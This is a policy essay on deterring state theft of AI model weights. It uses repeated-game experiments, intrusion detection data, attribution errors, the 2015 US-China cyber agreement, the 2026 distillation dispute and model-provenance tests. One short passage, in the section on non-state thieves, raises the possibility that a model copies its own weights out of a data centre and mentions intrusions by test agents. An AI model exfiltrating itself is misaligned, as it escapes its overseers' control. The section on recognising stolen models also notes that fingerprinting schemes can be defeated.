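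With these averages, the left side of the restraint condition is 0.28 for accurate signals and 0.11 for poor ones. Deterrence requires 0.18. A player with poor signals could therefore have earned more by violating in every round, although most did not try it.

The New York experiment shows a similar pattern. In the simplest equilibrium, players would be more likely to hold back after a good signal than after a bad one, by 29 percentage points with perfect information and 37 with private signals. The actual differences were 35 points with perfect information and 30 with private signals.

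Doubt makes people reluctant to punish, but a government that misses many thefts has less room for leniency. If it shared that reluctance, it could let so many thefts pass that its rival had no reason to stop.

Kayaba and colleagues also question whether people wait for a second violation. Their list of possible rules included many in which the player's response to the latest signal is partly random, as in generous tit-for-tat. Such rules, together with strict tit-for-tat, accounted for 53% of players with accurate signals and 59% with poor ones. Rules based on a longer history accounted for 38% with accurate signals and 21% with poor ones. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

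Many of these players were less consistent than the generous tit-for-tat of theory. When signals were accurate, the most common rule of this type was to hold back 87.5% of the time after a good signal and 50% of the time after a bad one.

Fudenberg and colleagues had added some random rules to their own list and still concluded that most leniency came from waiting. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether signals were public, so both conclusions could be right. Whether people wait or forgive at random matters because tit-for-two-tats is easier to exploit than random forgiveness. In both experiments, most people did not answer every apparent violation, and win-stay, lose-shift did not appear in significant numbers.

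### When a signal proves guilt

Better evidence could make people harsher if doubt makes them lenient. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this with 144 students in Konstanz in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing, and b was 2.25 times c. Both players saw one signal about each player's move, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time.

In one group, the signal errors were independent. In the other, two players who made the same choice always produced identical signals, either both right or both wrong. Different signals therefore proved that exactly one player had violated, and a player who had held back knew it was the partner. This test never raised a false alarm when both players held back, because their signals always matched. When only one player violated, the signals still matched 32% of the time, and the violation went undetected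 by this test.

In theory, the second group could sustain full restraint and the first group none, but restraint actually averaged 79% with independent signals and 78% with linked ones.

Players understood when the signals proved a partner's guilt, and they acted on it. Bao and colleagues estimate that 40% of the second group held back until the signals differed and then violated in every later round, while another 16% used a milder version modelled on tit-for-tat. In the first group, 76% held back in every round. After a player held back and the signals showed only the partner violating, the player held back again 79% of the time if the signals were independent, but 33% of the time if they proved the partner's guilt.

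Linked signals protected innocent partners from punishment, but some players still broke restraint, and their partners' harsh responses ended many relationships that leniency might have saved. Restraint fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with linked signals and by 9 points with independent ones. The equivalent for governments would be a forensic method that never accuses an innocent state. It would prevent feuds based on false alarms, but a government that answered every proven theft with permanent retaliation could lose much of the benefit.

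Conversation probably contributed to the high level of restraint in both groups. Every pair could chat for two minutes before each game, and nearly all used the time to agree on what to do. Few discussed how they would respond to bad signals.

### What a generous partner gets in return

So far, the players have chosen their own rules. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (2002), Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar instead fixed the partner's rule and watched how people responded. In each of 53 rounds, 205 participants in Amsterdam chose how many of ten coins to give to a partner, and each coin was worth twice as much to the partner as to them. The partner was a computer program that behaved like a person and gave back either the number of coins it had received in the previous round or one more.

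In the sessions with noise, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the rounds. Participants knew this could happen, but not when it had happened to their partner's gift.

| Partner's rule | Coins given without noise | Coins given with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the same number | 7.6 | 4.6 to 5.5 |
| Returns one more | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.8 |

The ranges cover three versions, in which the noise affected the participant's gifts, the partner's gifts or both. People gave the generous partner significantly more than the other partner when there was noise, but the difference was not significant without it.

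The strict partner passes on every accidental loss. If a participant means to give six coins and the computer reduces the gift to four, the strict partner returns four. A participant who also matches gifts then gives four, and the loss persists. The generous partner returns five, and two such replies restore the original level. People also formed a worse impression of the strict partner when there was noise, but their opinion of the generous one barely changed.

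This kind of generosity adds only one coin in ten, so it costs little and leaves little to exploit. It is different from ignoring a whole theft. A government could come closest to it by answering each theft with something slightly less harmful, so that a feud gradually shrinks. The government would need a range of possible responses and a way to compare their harm, and two governments may disagree about whether a response was milder.

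### How far the results apply to governments

The players in these experiments risked very little. At Harvard, a violation earned the violator about seven cents, and players took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. A government would have months and many advisers. More thought could make it less likely to retaliate by mistake, but also better at finding ways to exploit a lenient rival.

In every experiment except the one in Amsterdam, players also knew the exact error rates, whereas a government has to estimate its own. Without knowing the rates, a player cannot tell whether three bad signals in ten rounds are bad luck or cheating. Most of the experiments also made false alarms and missed detections equally common, which is unlikely for stolen weights. The Konstanz game with linked signals is the closest match because its proof of guilt involved no false alarms, and its players were less lenient.

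Players in the New York experiment also responded more strongly to signals with practice. The difference between their responses to good and bad signals grew from 23–26 percentage points in the first game to 51–59 points in the last. They had a new partner for each game, and after each one the experimenters showed them everything that both sides had done. Two governments can't start again with a new partner and may never learn the truth about earlier incidents. They might therefore behave more like players in the early games than in the later ones, which produced most of the results above.

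Games at Harvard lasted about eight rounds, or two years if each round represents three months. Even the Tokyo games averaged only about 30 rounds, or seven and a half years. Games this short provide little evidence about which rules would last through decades of rivalry. Partners also had the same payoffs and, except in some of the Amsterdam sessions, the same quality of information. None of the experiments included a third player who could commit a violation and let someone else be blamed.

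Governments also act as groups, and Van Lange and colleagues cite research showing that groups cooperate substantially less with each other than individuals do. Because governments answer to a public, a leader who gives a partner the benefit of the doubt may have to defend the decision to people who see only the loss. Governments could therefore find it harder to sustain the leniency that players showed in private, particularly after a public accusation.

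Van Lange and colleagues cite the Soviet shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983 as evidence about states themselves, and describe the tension that followed as an echo. But without a series of matching reprisals, the case fits leniency after a first violation at least as well as tit-for-tat. The two rules differ most in how they respond to a second violation, so a single incident is not enough to tell them apart.

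## Detection times and wrong blame in recorded intrusions

Past intrusions can help a government estimate how often its own signals will be late or wrong. Security companies publish figures on how long intruders stay hidden, which give a reasonable idea of the detection lag, L. There is much less evidence on the other errors, and it consists mainly of individual cases.

### How long intruders stay hidden

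The best-known figure is for *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder goes undetected. It comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 a year earlier.

That median covers every kind of intruder, so it understates how long spies go unnoticed. Ransomware gangs cripple a victim's computers and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, and the median for espionage alone was 122 days. Because a median depends only on the middle value, espionage intrusions could last twice as long without changing the overall figure if most intrusions come to light within a month.

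Some intrusions go undetected for even longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against American technology companies, law firms and other businesses by groups that Google suspects of links to China. The intruders, who used a malicious program called BRICKSTORM, went undetected for 393 days on average. In several cases they copied the victim's source code, which is a fairly close parallel to stealing model weights. The 393 days are a mean, which a few very long intrusions may have raised, so the figure is not strictly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

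The table applies the earlier conditions for deterrence to these three figures. It assumes that rounds last a month and that the victim responds as soon as it discovers the intrusion. The fourth column assumes grim trigger and the standard payoffs. The last column assumes generous tit-for-tat with b = 3, c = 1, a monthly δ of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-detection rate of 30%.

| Intrusions | Days undetected | Lag (L) | Lowest monthly δ that deters | Highest g that deters |
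|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2025 (median) | 14 | 0 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Espionage, 2025 (median) | 122 | 3 | 0.84 | 41% |
| BRICKSTORM (mean) | 393 | 12 | 0.95 | 6% |

A government facing intruders as patient as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign could forgive almost none of the thefts it saw, but it would think it could forgive half if it relied on the overall median.

Dwell time is only a rough guide to L. It starts when the intruder gets in, but the theft may come months later. It ends at discovery, but someone still has to identify the intruder and tell the government before it can respond.

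Companies may be slow to disclose intrusions. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) describes a long hacking campaign against firms that run other companies' computer systems. One of them, Hewlett Packard, first found malicious code in 2012, and outside experts dated the infections to January 2010 or earlier. The intruders kept returning for at least five years. Service providers withheld information from the clients whose data was at risk, fearing lawsuits and bad publicity. American officials asked the providers to warn their customers but could not force them to. If an AI laboratory behaved the same way, its government might continue to show restraint long after the laboratory knew about a theft.

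### Intrusions that nobody finds

These averages all leave out the intrusions that nobody found. The BRICKSTORM investigations show how easily an intrusion can be missed. In many cases, the victim had already deleted the records that would have shown how the intruders got in. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly keep such records for 90 days, less than a quarter of the time these intruders stayed. In several cases the intruders' program was gone too, and investigators found it only in old backups. Without those backups, some of these intrusions might never have entered the average.

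The average detection time can be a poor guide to the missed-detection rate, β. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance each month of finding an intruder, who leaves without a trace after a year. They find 72% of intruders, after 5.3 months on average. If their monthly chance drops to 5%, they find only 46%, but the average for those they find rises just slightly, to 5.9 months.

In this example β has almost doubled, from 28% to 54%, but the published figure has barely moved, and the victim would not see the change in its own statistics. Even if its rival is very patient, the victim can now forgive only 26% of the thefts it sees, down from 53%.

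The average dwell time can even rise when detection improves. If companies began searching their old backups, they would find more intrusions from years ago, which would raise the average although fewer thefts were escaping notice.

### When the victim was wrong

False alarms and misattribution have no equivalent of Mandiant's yearly figures. Some cases are well documented, but nobody knows how many correct judgements to compare them with, so these cases can't be used to estimate α or the share of thefts blamed on the wrong state.

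The best-known missed violation is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. A version existed by 2007. Iranian engineers saw the damage for some time but reportedly blamed faulty parts or their own mistakes. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found the worm, and other researchers then worked out its purpose. A theft of model weights would be harder to notice because it would not cause damage that could alert the victim.

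Iran appears to have eventually retaliated. A leaked NSA document from 2013 described Iranian attacks on American banks, which began in late 2011, as a response to Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The missed detection therefore seems to have delayed retaliation by some years.

A false alarm in August 2018 was much shorter. The US Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent attempt to break into its voter database. Within about two days, it learned that the party's Michigan branch had arranged a security test without telling it. The committee had not yet settled on a culprit, and nobody retaliated.

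In February 1998, intruders got into Pentagon computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Investigators called the episode Solar Sunrise. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The deputy defence secretary warned President Clinton that a cyber war might have begun. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq over the intrusions.

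Other intruders have misled investigators on purpose. An attack disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. About a month later, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged one of the main clues. By then American officials were privately blaming Russia, but the United States did not charge any Russian officers until October 2020. No one is known to have retaliated against North Korea for the attack.

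Intruders can mislead investigators by using another group's tools, as well as by forging clues. In October 2019, British and American agencies revealed that a Russian group had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them against targets in many countries, mainly in the Middle East. The operation had run for about 18 months, and the Iranian group almost certainly didn't know. A victim who recognised the tools would naturally have blamed Iran, though there is no public evidence that any victim retaliated.

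Guccifer 2.0 was a less successful disguise. In June 2016, the day after news broke that Russian government hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network, someone using this name claimed to be a Romanian who had carried out the hack alone. Reporters soon noticed that this person wrote poor Romanian. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies publicly identified the persona as a tool of Russian military intelligence. The United States had already expelled 35 Russian diplomats the previous month over interference in the election, so the false story did not divert retaliation from Russia.

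In the tit-for-tat model, B would have retaliated in the next round after each of these errors. The real victims took longer to decide, and the delay seems to have protected the innocent. A government that waited a month before responding would have avoided the mistakes of Solar Sunrise and the Michigan test, and probably the one about the Olympics, but it might still have blamed Iran for Russia's operation.

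Wrongful retaliation may happen without appearing in the record, because a wrong accusation that nobody corrects is recorded as correct, and some retaliation is secret. Known errors are also likely to be the ones that were easiest to discover.

### An accusation revised after two days

A dispute in August 2026 was about whether a group of intrusions had succeeded. On 26 August the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. It said a Chinese firm ran the platforms and that the firm's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) lists some of the supposed victims in its title.

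The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the American statement lacked evidence, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (2026). A day later, the Justice Department revised its statement to describe the organisations as targets, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026).

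The revision did not withdraw the accusation that China was behind the hacking. Attempted break-ins could also have justified seizing the domains, so the error probably didn't cause the response. But such an error matters for a state that answers in kind, because a successful theft harms the victim much more than a failed one. The error also makes the rest of the accusation easier for China to dismiss.

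China presents itself as the injured party. Feng, writing in the state-run Global Times, recalls that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. A spokesperson complained that the United States had never responded to the charge. Two weeks later, according to China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said China had the means to act against American espionage on Chinese companies. These are state media reports, so they are better evidence of China's position than of what the NSA did. If both governments believe their own accounts, each would see its next operation as a reply, like two contrite players who disagree about who is in bad standing.

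### A truce that neither side could verify

The same two countries had tried to agree on restraint in September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with stealing trade secrets, and by the summer of 2015 it seemed ready to impose sanctions. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so China sent a senior official to negotiate.

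The understanding therefore rested mainly on a threat of sanctions, not a threat to steal in return. This resembles the case of a state that has little to gain from theft but can punish its rival by other means.

Even a theft the United States detected might not break the agreement. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* points out that the text banned only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Both governments wanted to remain free to steal intellectual property for other purposes, such as national security. Navigation technology, for example, can serve an army or an industry, and a victim usually can't find out which one received it. The text also included the word "knowingly," so an accuser had to show what the other government knew. The 2026 American advisory on distillation alleged only that the Chinese government was probably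 aware of it.

The two countries also had no agreed way to check compliance, a criticism Mussington (2015) made in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* within months of the announcement. American officials had to infer compliance from their own intelligence and from the records of private security companies, which China could not see in full.

### What the counts of 2016 showed

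The most influential count came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. It identified 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected organisations in the United States. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports that the monthly figure peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015.

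The head of the NSA testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined, and the head of the CIA later said much the same. FireEye announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the drop in Chinese activity.

But most of the fall came before the two presidents' announcement. FireEye dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The break-ins also continued after the announcement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups get into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. The victims included semiconductor firms and an American healthcare organisation, though in several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network.

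The count also depends on the share of break-ins FireEye detected. A fall from 70 to 10 could mean that the hackers broke in six sevenths less often, or that they broke in just as often but hid it better, so that FireEye's detection rate fell from, say, 70% to 10%.

Late discovery would bias the count in the same direction. Suppose again that investigators have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden intruder, but this time intruders stay until someone finds them. By June 2016, investigators would have found 97% of the intrusions that began in September 2013, but only 61% of those that began in September 2015. A steady rate of hacking would then appear to have fallen by more than a third, which is a serious distortion but much too small to explain the whole decline.

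### Why the hacking seemed to fall

Some American officials credited their own pressure, including the charges of May 2014 and the threat of sanctions. The timing of the charges fits reasonably well, since the decline in intrusions that FireEye reported began around the middle of that year.

Reform inside China could explain the same dates. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. In MIT Technology Review, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that China kept the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. Some of the earlier thefts may have been private work that military units did for companies without Beijing's explicit permission. In repeated-game terms, those thefts would be execution errors, and Xi's reforms would have made them rarer.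 FireEye also doubted that the government directed all 72 groups, because they ranged from military units to contractors and criminals.

Less reassuringly, the hackers may have become harder to catch or moved to targets in other countries. The Cipher Brief reports both concerns. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia in 2015, which gives the second some support. But FireEye's combined count for the United States and 25 other countries fell, so the hackers would have had to move to places where FireEye had few customers.

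These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different responses. If American pressure caused the fall, keeping up the threat made sense. If Chinese reforms caused it, the threat may have mattered little. If the hackers had only learned to hide, the United States was rewarding a rival that was still stealing.

### How the United States decided that the truce had failed

That decision took more than a year, and US agencies disagreed for part of that time. In November 2017, prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies for commercial gain. In the spring of 2018, the US Trade Representative declared that China had violated the agreement. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that in July the State Department was still only monitoring whether China was keeping its commitment.

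Outside experts were unsure too. In April of that year, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms, partly because the terms were so ambiguous.

In November, the NSA official Rob Joyce said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* But he added that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. China rejected the accusation.

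The clearest American accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Department of Justice, in *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, charged two men with taking part in the campaign that Stubbs and colleagues later investigated. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated China's 2015 commitment. China called the charges unwarranted, and no court has tested them.

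According to the indictment, the campaign against service providers began in about 2014, and the group remained active into 2018. If that is right, a large commercial theft was under way when officials reported in 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined. The FBI and Hewlett Packard's successor company already had part of the evidence. The FBI had warned the company about infected computers in 2015, and the company was investigating break-ins at its clients throughout 2016.

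More than four years could therefore have passed between the first of these thefts and the formal accusation. Under grim trigger with the standard payoffs, punishment that comes four years late deters only a rival that values next year at 84% or more of this one. The actual punishment was also much milder than grim trigger, since the two men were unlikely ever to face an American court.

Segal and Laskai offer two accounts of why the thefts resumed, or seemed to. In the first, China never meant to stop, but moved the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in its Ministry of State Security, and the lull was a side effect of the move. The long campaign against service providers fits this account, because prosecutors link it to that ministry and say it continued through the lull.

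In the second account, China did hold back for a time, then saw less reason to as the United States restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. But the Trade Representative's finding that China had broken the agreement had helped justify those tariffs. Each government could therefore believe it was responding to the other's violation, and without an agreed record of what China had done since 2015, neither could easily prove the other wrong.

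## Theft of model weights: what the victim would see and how it could respond

If two governments tried to extend the 2015 understanding to AI models, they would find theft even harder to notice, because copying a model leaves the original intact.

### What a theft leaves behind

B is most likely to detect the theft while A is copying the weights. A leading model's weights are very large, so an unusual transfer out of a data centre may raise an alarm. Routine transfers between data centres can look much the same, which causes some false alarms. After the copying, B's only evidence is its access records, which companies commonly delete after 90 days, and whatever A does with the model.

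A may use the stolen model in ways that B cannot see. It can run the copy on its own machines for its researchers or intelligence service and never release it. If A does release a model about as good as B's, theft is only one possible explanation. A's developers may have distilled B's model through its public service, started from an open model or solved the problem themselves. They may also have learned B's methods without taking any files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), counts 44 ways to attack such knowledge and points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass on a valuable technique.

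Sudden progress is therefore weak evidence of theft. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company says a new design lets the model match models roughly three to four times its size. Developers do find such improvements, and a government that treated each one as theft would often raise false alarms.

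### Thieves with no government behind them

Even when B is certain that someone took its weights, the thief may not work for a state. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on its chip designs. An employee could take weights to sell them, to start a company or to please a foreign government, and B's logs might look the same in all three cases.

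Models also leak by accident or through people with legitimate access. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, recall that in 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately as an early version. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. They could use the model, which does not require having its weights.

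Thiergart adds that a model might copy its own weights out of the data centre. A government could not dismiss this possibility after the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents. If that happened, B might accuse A of a theft that no person had committed.

The best-documented cases are leaks and thefts by insiders, but states may also have stolen weights. Few thefts are known, which could mean that few happen or that victims miss most of them.

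### How well the laboratories are protected

In 2024 RAND published a report on protecting model weights, co-written by the chief executive of the security company Irregular. Irregular's summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The report set out the five security levels that later assessments use. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were completing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The 2026 reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 suggest only modest progress since then.

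In RAND's 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar scale to research know-how. They conclude that keeping this know-how from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and might need government help.

The levels describe how hard a theft would be, not how often the victim would notice one. A laboratory at level 3 could have a β of 20% or 80% against a skilled state, and its government would need separate tests to find out which. The government could, for example, have its own hackers attempt thefts without warning the security team and count how many the team caught.

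### Recognising a stolen model

If A puts a suspicious model online, B can question it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, propose a test based on distinctive mistakes. B searches thousands of multiple-choice questions for ones on which its own model chooses the same wrong answer by a wide margin, however the options are ordered. It keeps the 40 best questions on which an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer, then asks A's model these questions. If A's model descends from B's, it will tend to repeat the mistakes.

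Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs of models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8% of related ones. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19%, partly because they performed poorly when the two models received questions in different formats. When the formats matched, the best of them identified 82%.

An error rate of 1% is still high for a government that tests many models. Suppose B tests 100 foreign models, one of which descends from its own. On average, it would get 0.88 correct matches and about one false match, so any given match is slightly more likely to be false than true. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as the sole basis for attribution.

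A correct match would not prove theft either, because the related models in the experiment included distilled ones as well as direct modifications of the original weights. If A's model repeats the mistakes of B's model, A may have copied the weights or may only have trained on answers from B's model.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to put firmer limits on the errors. It starts with a list of possible ancestors and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the suspect, until none of those left stands out. The removed models are the likely ancestors. In tests with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average, so it rarely named a wrong one. But it can only name models on the list, and its guarantee limits how often it misses an ancestor, not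 how often it names a wrong model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that controls the risk of false accusations. A language model retains faint traces of the order of its training examples, because later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. If B shuffled its examples at random, an independent model could match that order only by chance, and B can calculate how likely that is. To convince anyone else, though, B would have to let them check its training records.

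All these tests need access to the suspect model or, for the one based on training order, at least to text the model has produced. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares the weights themselves, which a thief would have no reason to hand over. The experiments also used models much smaller than Z.AI's GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The models had at most 14 billion in the Stemma test and 3 billion in that of Qiu and colleagues.

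Deliberate evasion is the more serious gap. Stemma's error rates apply only if nobody has altered the model to avoid the test. Nasery and colleagues examined ten recent recognition schemes and found that a determined host could defeat most of them completely while keeping the model useful. A high detection rate on public models is therefore weak evidence of how often B would recognise a copy that an intelligence service wanted to disguise.

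### The distillation dispute of 2026

The closest real case concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting abilities from American models through millions of requests. The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign had run since at least late 2024 and Moonshot's since mid-2025. They also said the companies used grey-market resellers to get around regional limits and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

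A company can distil a model without stealing its weights, but it has to use the developer's own service, so the developer can record every request. Distillation should therefore be much easier to detect than weight theft, yet almost two years passed between the first alleged campaign and the joint advisory. Slow detection does not account for the whole delay, because American officials and companies had made less detailed accusations before the advisory.

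The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not count as a violation in the game between A and B. A government that wanted to treat such campaigns as violations would first have to agree on a broader rule with its rival.

The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, which looks like an error because Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The error may be limited to that list, and it does not refute the main charge. But like the hacking accusation that the Justice Department had revised eleven days earlier, it gives China an easy reason to doubt the rest.

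China replied the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own efforts. The dispute came just before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. China thus announced that it would treat an American response as a new offence, which is how an echo continues after its first violation.

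The named companies' answers matter less for the game than their government's, unless the companies can show that they acted without its knowledge. In November, Z.AI did not immediately respond when reporters asked about delays to its next model.

### How the United States responded

The United States was slow to punish anyone. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration waited to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had still listed no one over distillation.

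American developers responded sooner by making distillation harder. The three agencies had advised them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they found and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. In October Anthropic announced new safeguards. People who spoke to The Business Times said better safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release.

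Such defences reduce c, the violator's gain, without imposing a punishment that might provoke retaliation. They also do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, since an innocent customer only gets worse answers for a while. B loses this option once its weights have been stolen, because the thief can run the copy without B's service.

On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in other countries. Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The rule hurts some of the companies in the advisory, but its stated purpose is to restrict computing power and doesn't mention distillation. If Washington meant it partly as a punishment for distillation, Beijing could not tell whether ending distillation would get the rule lifted, so the rule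 gives China little reason to stop.

### Intrusions run by AI

AI agents could make the thief harder to identify. Lee (2026), a technology policy specialist, argues in the essay *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace than those using American ones, partly because Chinese developers don't report on criminals who misuse their models. An attacker who runs an open model on private machines leaves no records with the model's developer.

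Lee's main example is a cyberattack on Taiwan in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not say who was responsible.

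Investigators may recognise a group of human hackers by its tools, but also by habits such as its working hours, its repeated mistakes or the way it writes code. If many groups use the same few AI models to carry out intrusions, differences in these habits could shrink. Cheap agents also allow companies and criminals to attempt intrusions that once required a state, which gives B more suspects.

The evidence so far is mixed. Lee also cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 could evidently still identify the groups. AI also helps defenders. After an intrusion into its own systems, Hugging Face used AI agents to sort more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

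But Hugging Face could not tell from those events whose agents had caused them. AI seems likely to help investigators more in working out how an intrusion happened than who ordered it. Even if investigators correctly trace an intrusion to a contractor, they may not know who ordered it, because one contractor may serve several agencies, as did the Chinese firm whose hacking platforms the United States seized in August.

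### A worked example

The restraint condition with a lag gives a rough idea of how good B's detection has to be. A has no reason to steal as long as

δ^(L+1)(1 − g)(1 − α − β) ≥ c/b.

Let rounds last a month, with b = 3 and c = 1, so the right-hand side is 0.33. Let δ be 0.97, so A values a point next year at 69% of a point now. Suppose also that B raises a false alarm in 2% of peaceful months, or a 22% chance of at least one in a peaceful year. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for weight theft.

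| Thefts missed (β) | Lag (L) | Left side at g = 0 | Highest g that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 months | 0.26 | none |
| 60% | none | 0.37 | 9.6% |
| 20% | 12 months | 0.52 | 36.5% |
| 20% | none | 0.76 | 55.9% |

If B misses 60% of thefts and takes 13 months to respond to the rest, A gains by stealing every month, even if B never forgives. To deter A, B would have to miss at most 48% of thefts or respond within four months. Espionage went undetected for a median of about four months in Mandiant's 2025 cases, so B would have almost no time to work out who was responsible.

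With these numbers, catching more thefts helps more than catching them sooner. Reducing β from 60% to 20% doubles the left side of the condition, while removing the 12-month lag raises it by 44%.

Wrong blame can undo much of that improvement. Suppose B misses 20% of thefts, responds after 13 months and blames the wrong party for 30% of the thefts it detects. A's thefts then go unanswered 44% of the time, and the highest g that deters A falls from 36.5% to about 8%. If B blamed the wrong party more than 36% of the time, no level of retaliation in kind would deter A. By making wrong blame more common, AI-run intrusions could end an arrangement that would otherwise survive, even if B kept detecting as many of them.

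### Rules of response

Requiring strong evidence before retaliating protects innocent rivals, but it can also let careful thieves go unpunished. Suppose B's alarms miss 20% of thefts, and B retaliates only if an alarm goes off and a test like Stemma also matches A's newest model to B's. If the alarms' errors are independent of the test's, false accusations fall from 2% of months to 0.02%. B still responds to 70% of thefts, and with a 12-month lag it can forgive 29% of the thefts it confirms.

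That is a good trade as long as A releases the model and doesn't disguise it. If A keeps the model private, B can't run the test, so A can steal without risk. B would do better to accept several kinds of strong evidence, such as a stolen file on A's servers or an intercepted order, and ignore weak signs like sudden progress by A.

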